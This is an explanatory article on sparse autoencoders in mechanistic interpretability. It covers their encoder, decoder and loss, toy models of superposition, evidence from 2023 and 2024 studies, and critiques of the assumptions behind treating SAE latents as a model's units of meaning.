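# Why researchers dispute that sparse autoencoders find the units of meaning in transformers

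## What a sparse autoencoder does to a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the larger model as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a long list it has learned. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal terminology. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a neural network's behaviour. The method builds on decades of work in sparse coding, which neuroscientists had used to break natural images into simple components (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). In 2023 two teams reported that SAEs could find readable directions in small language models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré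 la Tour and colleagues, 2024) then described an SAE with 16 million directions for OpenAI's GPT-4. Many researchers came to treat such directions as the model's own units of meaning, a view that is now disputed.

### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

Language models such as GPT-4 are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes each token through a stack of layers to predict the next token. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, so researchers talk about directions in "activation space".

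For each token, a transformer carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, through all its layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

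Within a layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block, processes each token separately. The hidden units of the MLP block are its neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a function called ReLU, which changes negative results to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An MLP block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

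A whole layer is too big to understand at once, because the volume of its activation space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic see no way to search or enumerate such a space unless it splits into parts that people can understand one at a time. Neurons were the obvious first candidates, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so gives the individual numbers in an MLP block distinct roles in the computation. The individual numbers in the residual stream don't have distinct roles because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, without changing the model's behavior.

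Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many other neurons in the model were also hard to interpret. When one of the authors graded a sample of units blind, the median neuron scored zero, meaning the grader could not form a hypothesis about what it represented. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If that is right, the units to look for are directions that each involve many neurons, and they should outnumber the neurons.

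### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. For an activation x, the encoder computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

Each learned unit of the SAE is called a latent, and the matrix W_e has one row per latent. Each row works as a detector. The encoder multiplies each number in the row by the matching number in x, sums the products, adds an offset from the list b_e, and replaces a negative result with zero. The results form a list f, called the code, with one number for each latent. A latent is active on this input if its number is above zero.

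The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is one latent's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, then sums the results and a fixed offset b_d. In Bricken and colleagues' main experiment, the activations came from 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer, and the dictionary had 4,096 directions.

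Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to lower the average, over a very large number of activations (8 billion in that experiment), of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where m is the number of latents. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, a multiple λ of the sum of the latents' values. Researchers choose λ by hand. A higher λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. No one gives the SAE a list of concepts to look for.

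The penalty does essential work here. With more directions than dimensions, there are endlessly many ways to add up directions and arrive at the same activation, so good reconstruction alone cannot single out one code. A tiny example with made-up numbers makes this visible. Let the activation be x = (3, 4), and let the dictionary contain three directions, each of length 1:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1)
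- d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose that the rows of W_e are these same directions, that b_e = (−4, −5, −0.5), that b_d is zero and that λ = 1. Multiplying x with the three rows gives 3, 4 and 5. Adding the offsets gives −1, −1 and 4.5, and ReLU turns this into the code f = (0, 0, 4.5). The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, the sparsity cost is 4.5, and the loss is 4.75. Here is how that code compares with two others that the same dictionary allows:

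| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sparsity cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The codes in the first two rows both rebuild the activation perfectly, as does any mixture of the two. Of these, the code with one active latent has the lowest penalty and so the lowest loss. But the penalty also pulls latents towards zero, so the loss is lower still when that latent is 4.5 instead of 5, where it reaches its minimum even though the reconstruction is slightly wrong. Gao and colleagues describe this pull as a general bias of the penalty. If directions could be any length, doubling the length of d₃ and halving its latent's value would halve the penalty without changing the output. SAE designers usually prevent this by holding every direction at length 1.

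The TopK variant that Gao and colleagues use keeps only the k largest latents for each activation and sets the others to zero, instead of using such a penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit across a whole batch of activations, so a complicated input can have more active latents than a simple one.

### Labels, scores and interventions

The SAE produces directions and numbers, and people have to label the latents. They usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which a latent is most active and look for what those passages have in common. Labels can be very crude. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), which uses an SAE with 131,072 latents on the model GPT-OSS-20B, a latent's label is just the five tokens on which it reached its highest values. Another method lists the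 tokens that a latent's direction makes the model more likely to output. Shu and colleagues show one latent whose sample text discusses cooked starch and whose direction makes tokens such as "food", "Foods" and "consumer" more likely.

The passages that activate a unit most strongly can make it look more specific to one meaning than it is. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script in detail. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, so the label clearly fits. But the share is 98% among the latent's strongest activations and only 25% among its weakest. The team also warns that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only their top examples.

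A sparse autoencoder can have thousands or millions of latents, too many for people to interpret by hand, so language models do most of the labelling and grading. The procedure goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Researchers give a language model passages on which a unit is active, and it writes a short description. A model then uses only that description to predict how active the unit will be on each token of new passages. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless description scores around 0. Over 1,000 of the GPT-2 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

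SAE researchers adopted the same test. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for the first five latents in one dictionary, whose latents are in arbitrary order. The description "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scores 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" scores 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scores −0.11, slightly worse than no description at all. Scores therefore vary a great deal between latents, even in a dictionary with a higher average score than neurons.

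Scores from different papers are often not comparable, because newer versions of the test give the judge an easier task. In detection scoring, the judge decides only whether a passage activates the unit. In fuzzing, it decides which tokens in an activating passage activate the unit. SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, uses 15 passages to write the description and 14 new ones to check it, ten of them random, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). The score is the share of the 14 that the judge gets right, so a judge that always answered "none" would score about 0.71 on a rarely active unit. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automated scores to choices like these in the scoring pipeline.

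Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high score, although the unit is inactive on most uses of the word. A random sample of text contains few other uses of "stop", so false positives barely lower the score. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and units become more specific.

Even a perfect score would show only when a unit is active, not what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron active on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might be used to count sentences. One way to find out is ablation, in which researchers subtract a latent's contribution from the activation, let the rest of the model run and compare the predictions. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that is active on apostrophes, which mainly lowered the model's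 score for "s" as the next token. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script.

Researchers can also steer a model by raising a latent's activation and observing the output. The same team prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue with more numbers, and held the Arabic latent at its highest observed value. The model then produced text that fitted the latent's label. These checks are informative because SAE training uses only activations and no information about the model's later computation, so sensible effects on the output cannot be a mere by-product of the training. However, the team says it picked this latent and a few others because they were easy to analyse. It also used a one-layer model, in which a latent's effect on the output is close to linear.

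### Latents and features

A latent is a direction that the SAE learned, plus a rule for when it is active. A feature is a property of the input that the model is thought to represent and use. Cunningham and colleagues write g for the unknown "ground truth network features" and f for the entries of the learned dictionary, and their method aims to learn an f close to every g. Some later papers also use separate words. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls the SAE's units latents, and a footnote in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) says only that a latent "may encode" a feature.

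Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a property the model itself uses and for a unit of an SAE. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the model's own activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it, then use the same word for SAE units. Bricken and colleagues also use the word both ways, though they ask whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and decline to take a side. This double use makes claims ambiguous. "The SAE found 4,096 features" could mean that the dictionary has 4,096 entries, which is trivially true, or that the model was already using those 4,096 properties, which is a bold claim.

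In the example above, the SAE represented (3, 4) with a single latent. If the model's later layers use the two numbers separately, as one property with strength 3 and another with strength 4, then the features are d₁ and d₂. If the two properties occurred together in these proportions often enough for training to produce d₃, the SAE would still return (0, 0, 4.5), because that code has the lowest loss.

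## The case for sparse autoencoder latents as the model's units of meaning

An SAE can learn a direction that the model never uses as a unit, but proponents argue that latents in real language models should mostly match features. Their argument starts from how a network behaves when there are more useful features than dimensions to represent them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this behavior in networks small enough to understand completely.

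### A network with more features than dimensions

The team made up its own data. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is, by definition, one feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

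Column i of W is feature i's direction in the m-dimensional space. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with that direction, adds an offset b_i and applies ReLU. Training reduces the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance, a number representing how much the feature would help with a real task.

This data reflects three assumptions about the world: useful features are rare, they outnumber neurons, and some matter more than others. Rarity is easy to see in language, where most tokens have nothing to do with, say, Martin Luther King. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have learned facts about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens.

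In one experiment the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions. Without the ReLU, it always kept the five most important features, at right angles, and ignored the other fifteen. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as every feature was always active. But as the team made the features active less often, the network represented more of them, in directions no longer at right angles.

Overlapping directions have a cost, called interference: when one feature is active, the readings of others change too. For the network without a ReLU, the loss behaves like

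Σ I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ I_j (W_i · W_j)²

where I is importance and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In this network an extra feature never earns back its interference. The ReLU changes the balance. If only one feature is active, an overlap that pushes another feature's reading below zero costs nothing, because ReLU turns the negative number into the correct answer, zero. A negative offset does the same for small positive overlaps.

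### Five features in two dimensions

The smallest example in the paper has five features and two dimensions. When the features are always active, the network represents only the two most important ones. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network represents four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

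Suppose the five directions have length 1 and the offset is −0.31 for every feature. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31. All other pairs are 144° apart and have a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the dot products of h with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. After the offset and the ReLU, the first reading is 0.69 and the others are zero. The network has identified the right feature, but the reading is lower than the feature's true strength. Trained networks compensate with longer vectors. With a length of 1.20 and an offset of −0.45, the reading would be 1.

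Two active features are another matter:

| Active at strength 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neighbouring features reinforce each other, so the network recovers features 1 and 2 correctly when they are active together. Features 1 and 3 nearly cancel, leaving each with a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the offset removes. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so the network reports feature 2 instead of the two features that are present. No other way of reading the two-number activation h would fix this, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to exactly the point that feature 2 would produce alone at strength 0.62.

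The scheme therefore works only if such combinations are rare. If each feature is active half of the time, 84% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. If each is active 5% of the time, the share falls to 10%, and at 1% it falls to 2%. The network can represent five features in two dimensions with occasional errors, which become less frequent as the features become rarer.

### An abrupt switch

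Elhage and colleagues found that networks switch to superposition abruptly, which they call a phase change. The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can ignore one feature, or it can give the two features opposite directions, +1 and −1. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second a lower importance I, and let each be active with probability p. Without offsets, the comparison takes only a few lines. Ignoring the second feature costs I·p/3 on average. Opposite directions cost nothing unless both features are active, which happens with probability p², and then they cost (1 + I)/6 on average. Sharing the dimension is therefore better when

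p < 2I / (1 + I)

When the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the best of these solutions jumps from giving it no direction to giving it a full-length one as p falls below about 0.18.

Trained networks showed similar jumps, though not everywhere. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly and found that one of the transitions is smooth. Researchers at Redwood Research repeated the experiment and found that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions. The all-or-nothing pattern has also appeared in later toy models. In the 1,000-feature model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), nearly every feature's direction has a length close to 0 or 1.

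Superposition would matter less if a network could only store features this way and had to unpack them before using them. The team therefore trained networks to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons. The straightforward method uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When features were rare enough, the networks computed approximate values for more than 20, and their neurons became polysemantic. When features were moderately rare, some neurons in a network served one feature and others served many. In many neurons, one main feature produced the strongest activations and a mixture of features produced the weaker ones, a pattern researchers had already seen in language models.

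### What the toy model says about real models

Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from these results that real networks noisily simulate larger networks in which every feature would have its own neuron. Polysemantic neurons would then be a side effect of this compression.

"Toy Models of Superposition" says that the superposition hypothesis is true "in certain toy models" and calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Its argument for real networks is that the toy model's predictions fit what researchers had observed. Real layers contain a mixture of readable and polysemantic neurons. In the image model InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth, as one would expect if later layers detect rarer things. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because that layer separates rare cases such as "die" in German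 from "die" in English. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition itself would probably carry over to real networks, but they were much less sure about the pentagons and other neat shapes, which they found almost "too elegant to be true".

Groups at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so there is little doubt about the toy model. But its features are known only because the researchers put them there, and no list of features exists for a language model. The researchers struggled even to define a feature. "Toy Models of Superposition" provisionally defines it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition it describes as "slightly circular".

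### How many directions there are, and when one can recover them

Two dimensions hold a pentagon at best, but a language model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, though the number grows exponentially with d if small overlaps are allowed. A standard estimate for randomly chosen directions is that 512 dimensions can hold about 100,000 of them without any two having a cosine above 0.3. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the count, to about 10 billion.

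A network with many feature directions can't necessarily use them all at once, because interference adds up. If K features with random directions are active at full strength in d dimensions, they typically disturb the reading of any other feature by about √(K/d). In 512 dimensions, the disturbance is about 0.2 for 20 active features, which a network could filter out, and about 1 for 500, which would obscure the signal.

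Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, makes the limit precise. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, explain how it applies to neural networks. Suppose that N features produce an activation with M dimensions through a fixed matrix, that at most K features are active at once, and that one knows the matrix. One can then recover the strength of every feature, with high probability, if

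M > c · K log(N/K)

for some constant c. With 100,000 features of which 50 are active, K log(N/K) is about 380. The matrix also has to keep sparse codes apart: two different combinations of up to K features must not produce the same activation. The pentagon meets this condition for K = 1 and fails it for K = 2, as features 1 and 3 showed.

The formula also implies that far fewer features can be recovered than the exponential number of directions suggests. If each feature is active with a fixed probability, adding features also raises the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the number of recoverable features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, at a ratio that depends on how rarely each feature is active. Ignoring the constant, features active on one token in a thousand allow about 145 features per dimension, and those active on one in a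 million allow about 72,000.

Researchers don't know the matrix for a real model, so they must learn the directions and the codes together from the activations alone, which is what sparse dictionary learning does. According to Klindt and colleagues, sparse coding should in theory still recover the true features, apart from their order and scale.

All of these results assume that the activation is a linear function of the features. Identifiability theory, which studies when data are enough to determine the hidden variables behind them, offers a reason to expect this. Klindt and colleagues rely on a theorem about a network trained to sort inputs into classes, with a linear classifier as its last step. If the data come from a certain kind of process that produces clusters, and training reaches the lowest possible loss, then the network's activations are a linear function of the variables that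 generated the data. But the theorem assumes that there are as many variables as dimensions, and superposition means that there are more variables than dimensions. Klindt and colleagues point out this gap, and also note that the theory tends to assume variables that are all active at once, while sparse coding needs most of them to be zero. The theorem therefore doesn't yet justify the linearity that the earlier results assume.

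Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. An SAE's encoder approximates the code with one matrix multiplication and one ReLU, and Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such an encoder can't achieve the best possible recovery. Bricken and colleagues saw this limit as an advantage, because a more powerful algorithm might extract information from the activations that the model itself can't read. An SAE is built much like the model's own MLP layers, so the model can plausibly find whatever the SAE finds.

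### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

The inference from all this is short. If an activation is a sum of feature directions, if only a few features are active on any token, and if there are more features than dimensions, then activations have the form that sparse dictionary learning is designed to take apart. Cunningham and colleagues write each activation as

x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + a_N g_N

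where the g's are the directions of the network's features, and almost all of the a's are zero. An SAE trained on enough activations should learn a direction close to each g. Its latents should also be easier to interpret than neurons, because each would stand for one feature while a neuron mixes several. Sparsity makes superposition worthwhile for the network, and the same sparsity lets a researcher undo it. Each "if" is a premise about the model, and the toy experiments built all of them in.

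A complete list of a model's features would let researchers make claims about everything the model can do, such as the claim that it has no mechanism for deliberate deception. Elhage and colleagues describe producing such a list as equivalent to solving superposition.

Sparse dictionary learning was one of three routes they proposed. Another was to train models without superposition, and Bricken and colleagues report that Anthropic spent a good deal of time on this before giving up. They trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A small example shows why. Four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about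 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the network does better with a polysemantic neuron. This counterexample, which comes from superposition's leading proponents, shows that polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, although superposition would explain them.

### The evidence from 2023

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on 100 billion tokens each, from different random starting points. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the activations of each transformer's 512 neurons. Of the 4,096 latents in the main SAE, 168 were never active in a large sample of text, and another 292 were active on less than one token in a million. The team excluded both groups from its analysis.

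In the blind grading of 162 latents and neurons, the median latent scored 12 out of 14 and the median neuron scored zero. The rater gave points for confidence in an interpretation, for how well the unit's activity and its effect on the output fitted that interpretation, and for how specific the interpretation was. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, which makes the test harder than the usual one of looking only at the examples that activate a unit most strongly. The gap is very large, but the sample was small, the only rater belonged to the team, and the neurons' low rating has since been disputed.

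Automated tests on many more units gave similar results. Anthropic's model Claude wrote and tested descriptions of the units, and latents scored significantly higher for interpretability than neurons. In another test, Claude had to judge from a unit's description whether the unit would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

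To check whether the SAE was just picking out neurons that were already readable, the team examined the latent that responds to Arabic script. Its direction has substantial weights on at least 27 neurons. When the team searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script, they found one neuron with one such example. Someone who studied the model neuron by neuron would have missed this latent.

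Latents might also reflect patterns in text and have little to do with what the model learned. To test this, the team shuffled the numbers in each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the scrambled model. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or a full stop. The others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the team could not make much sense of them. The team concluded that training the transformer had created a richer structure than the text alone supplies.

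The team also compared latents across the two transformers. They matched each latent from the first model with the latent from the second whose activity on the same text was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. Such close matches would be surprising if latents were artifacts of one model or one training run, although later tests with other seeds and dictionary sizes have given more mixed results.

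The team also measured how much of the model's performance the dictionary preserves. It replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction and compared the drop in performance with the drop from setting all the activations to zero. By this measure, the main dictionary kept 79% of the MLP block's contribution to predicting text, and one with 131,072 latents kept 94.5%. The team advises taking these figures "with a significant grain of salt". It expects a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would take many more latents.

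At about the same time, Cunningham and colleagues studied models with more layers, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, focusing mostly on the residual stream. They also compared sparse autoencoder latents with stronger alternatives than individual neurons. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Another was independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the values are as far as possible from a bell curve. This favours directions whose values are usually near zero and occasionally large. The comparison also included random directions and the individual numbers of the residual stream.

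In a comparison of 150 units from each method, SAE latents had clearly the highest automated interpretability scores in the early layers of Pythia-70M. Their advantage shrank in later layers. They did about as well as ICA in layer 4 and offered hardly any improvement in the last layer. The paper suggests that later features may be too complex for the scoring method, which looks only at inputs, but allows that SAEs may work less well there. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored just as well as larger ones, so high scores don't by themselves show that a model has more features than dimensions. The larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more completely at the same level of interpretability.

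A second experiment tested whether latents matter to the model's behaviour. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran a second version of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and copied the values of selected latents from that run into the first. They then measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the second sentence. Reaching a given closeness took fewer replacements and smaller changes to the activations with SAE latents than with PCA directions. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. This is what proponents would expect, since they argue that sparsity leads the SAE to the right directions. The experiment covered only one simple task, though, and the researchers say more work is needed to show that the result generalises.

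Their reconstructions also lost a lot of information. When they replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

### Larger models, and what the proponents claim

The method might still have worked only on tiny models. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported interpretable latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest dictionary had about 34 million latents. Some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and the team could use them to steer the model. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 followed in June. The scale of these projects did much to establish SAEs as the standard tool for decomposing activations. As recently as March 2026, *Navigating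 the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) described them as a scalable way to obtain "sparse, interpretable latent features".

The researchers who built the case for latents as the model's real units have been more cautious about it than many who adopted it. Elhage and colleagues could say that sparse features are the "ground truth" of their toy model and more than a useful interpretation. Bricken and colleagues, who studied language models, called their position on whether models are really composed of features "agnostic", though they added that the similarity between their two transformers suggests that features have "some existence beyond individual models". Their experiments also left them more confident that some version of the superposition hypothesis is true.

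The qualification "some version" matters because the same experiments had changed the paper's picture of superposition. In the toy model, features push each other apart and spread out evenly, but the one-layer transformer's latents formed tight clusters, such as several latents for Arabic script and, in one large dictionary, over a hundred for the word "the" in different contexts. "Towards Monosemanticity" suggests that features with similar effects on the output may have similar directions, and that some features may be continuous families of directions rather than single ones. It conjectures that there is an ideal set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would find and a smaller one summarises, but allows that the number of features in a model may not be well defined.

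They also had no reliable way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. They first hoped to pick the dictionary that describes the activations with the least total information, but that measure did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. They ended up relying on inspection by eye, reconstruction error, how often latents were active, and tests on toy data, and said they were to some extent "wandering in the dark". Cunningham and colleagues looked for a level of sparsity beyond which reconstruction suddenly gets much worse, as one might expect if activations consisted of a definite number of parts. They found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction instead, and took it as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

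## The assumptions the case rests on, taken one by one

The smooth trade-off that Cunningham and colleagues found doesn't refute the case for SAEs, but it makes one want to know which assumption could be wrong. Critics have identified six between them:

1. All, or nearly all, of a model's features are linear. Each has a direction, and one can read the feature's strength by measuring how far the activation extends along it.
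2. A layer has more features than dimensions.
3. Only a few features are active on any one input.
4. An activation is the sum of its features, with nothing left over and nothing counted twice.
5. Each feature has a single meaning that people can grasp.
6. The SAE's training objective picks out the directions of these features and no others.

The linear representation hypothesis, as researchers usually state it, combines premises 1 and 4. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) instead treat linearity and one-dimensionality as separate assumptions, and add that a dictionary trained on one layer assumes that features don't develop across several layers. A model could fail any one of the six premises while satisfying the other five, and the autoencoder's latents would then not be the model's units of meaning.

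### Directions, numbers and sparsity

Premise 1 is that each feature, like an SAE latent, has one direction and one number. Suppose instead that a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, like the tip of a clock hand. No single direction can represent every time, because each direction from the centre leads to only one. If an SAE can use only one active latent to represent the time, it needs directions all the way around the circle. It needs 32 to get within 10% of the radius everywhere, and 315 to get within 1%. If two latents could be active at once, four directions (up, down, left and right) would reproduce the circle exactly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves more generally that if an SAE can use fewer directions at once than a feature has dimensions, the number of latents it needs grows without limit as the permitted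 error shrinks. A person labelling the 32 latents would find clear meanings such as "around three o'clock" and could easily miss that the model is representing a single quantity.

In the toy model, premise 1 is true by construction, because the equation h = Wx gives every feature a direction. Later theory often starts from the same equation. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for instance, adopts it as an assumption and cites the toy-model paper. The main independent evidence for linear features is that researchers have found many directions that predict a concept or change a model's behaviour. This shows that some features are linear. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) present the progression from toy model to SAE as an example for other research, but call linear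 representation "at best a useful approximation".

Premise 2 explains why the dictionary has to be larger than the activation. Without it, methods such as PCA and ICA, which return at most one direction per dimension, might be enough. Anthropic's experiments with networks without superposition showed that polysemantic neurons don't establish the premise. A rotation can also produce them. If two features have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), each feature changes both numbers in the activation, so both neurons look polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so a rotation separates the features without interference. An SAE with more than two latents could only leave the extra ones unused or split features that were already whole. This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by whether feature directions overlap and whether one can still recover the features, without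 mentioning neurons.

The toy model provides some evidence for this premise, since its networks learned to represent surplus features that they could have left out. For language models, proponents point out that the models store information about a great many things, but this supports the premise only if each of those things has its own feature. Researchers still dispute whether trained language models pack unrelated features together.

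Sparsity, premise 3, is plausible for names and topics but less plausible for a property such as the formality of a text, which is never quite absent. Suppose that formality varies evenly between 0 and 1 along its own direction. The SAE's fixed offset can supply the average, 0.5, which leaves a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.08. A latent that tracked formality exactly would remove this error but add 0.5λ to the average sparsity penalty. With λ = 1, even a latent that is active only on the most formal texts adds at least as much to the penalty as it removes from the error, so learning one would not lower the training loss. The model could therefore use formality on every token while the dictionary had no latent for it. The premise held in the toy experiments because the researchers set the sparsity themselves.

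### Elephants counted twice

Lucius Bushnaq, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that researchers often treat premise 4 as a consequence of features being linear and one-dimensional, when it is a further assumption. He imagines a language model with features for a thousand animals, all in a fifty-dimensional part of activation space. Fifty attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length, span the same fifty dimensions, so each animal's direction is a particular mix of attribute directions.

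The model uses both kinds of feature. Some circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out one task) read the animal directions to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others read the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal in the room could be a problem for people with allergies. The model also uses the size direction for houses and economies.

A version with two dimensions shows the problem. Let "large" be the direction (1, 0), "grey" the direction (0, 1) and "elephant" the direction (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions an elephant, the activation is (0.8, 0.6). A circuit that reads the elephant direction gets 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, one that reads "large" gets 0.8, and one that reads "grey" gets 0.6. All three features are linear, and all three readings are correct. The table compares ways of writing the activation as a sum of them:

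| Elephant | Large | Grey | Sum | Sparsity cost (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | (1.6, 1.2) | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.2 |

Only the third row has the values that the model's circuits read, but it adds up to twice the activation. "Elephant" already contains the largeness and the greyness, so including the attributes counts them again. Halving every value, as in the last row, corrects the sum but makes the values wrong. The elephant circuit still reads 1, but a diagram based on this dictionary would attribute 0.5 of it to the elephant latent and 0.5 to the attributes.

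Choosing one kind of feature doesn't help much either. If the dictionary's features are animals, which the sparsity penalty favours here, the circuits for elephant facts look simple, but a circuit that uses size has small connections to a thousand animals. If the features are attributes, the size circuit becomes simple, but a circuit that links "cat" and "space" to rainbows has connections to fifty attributes. Both kinds of circuit can be in the same layer, and nothing in training makes them use the same basis.

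Several commenters replied that the attributes are the real base units. In this model, they argued, an elephant is a bundle of attributes that tend to occur together. If an elephant and a rabbit had all the same attributes, the model couldn't tell them apart. A real elephant feature would need its own direction, which would stay the same whether the elephant was grey or pink. One commenter imagined further training that teaches the model how many points each animal's name is worth in Scrabble. The new circuits would detect a bundle that includes the Scrabble score, while the old ones would still detect the old bundle, so the two would have no common representation of an elephant.

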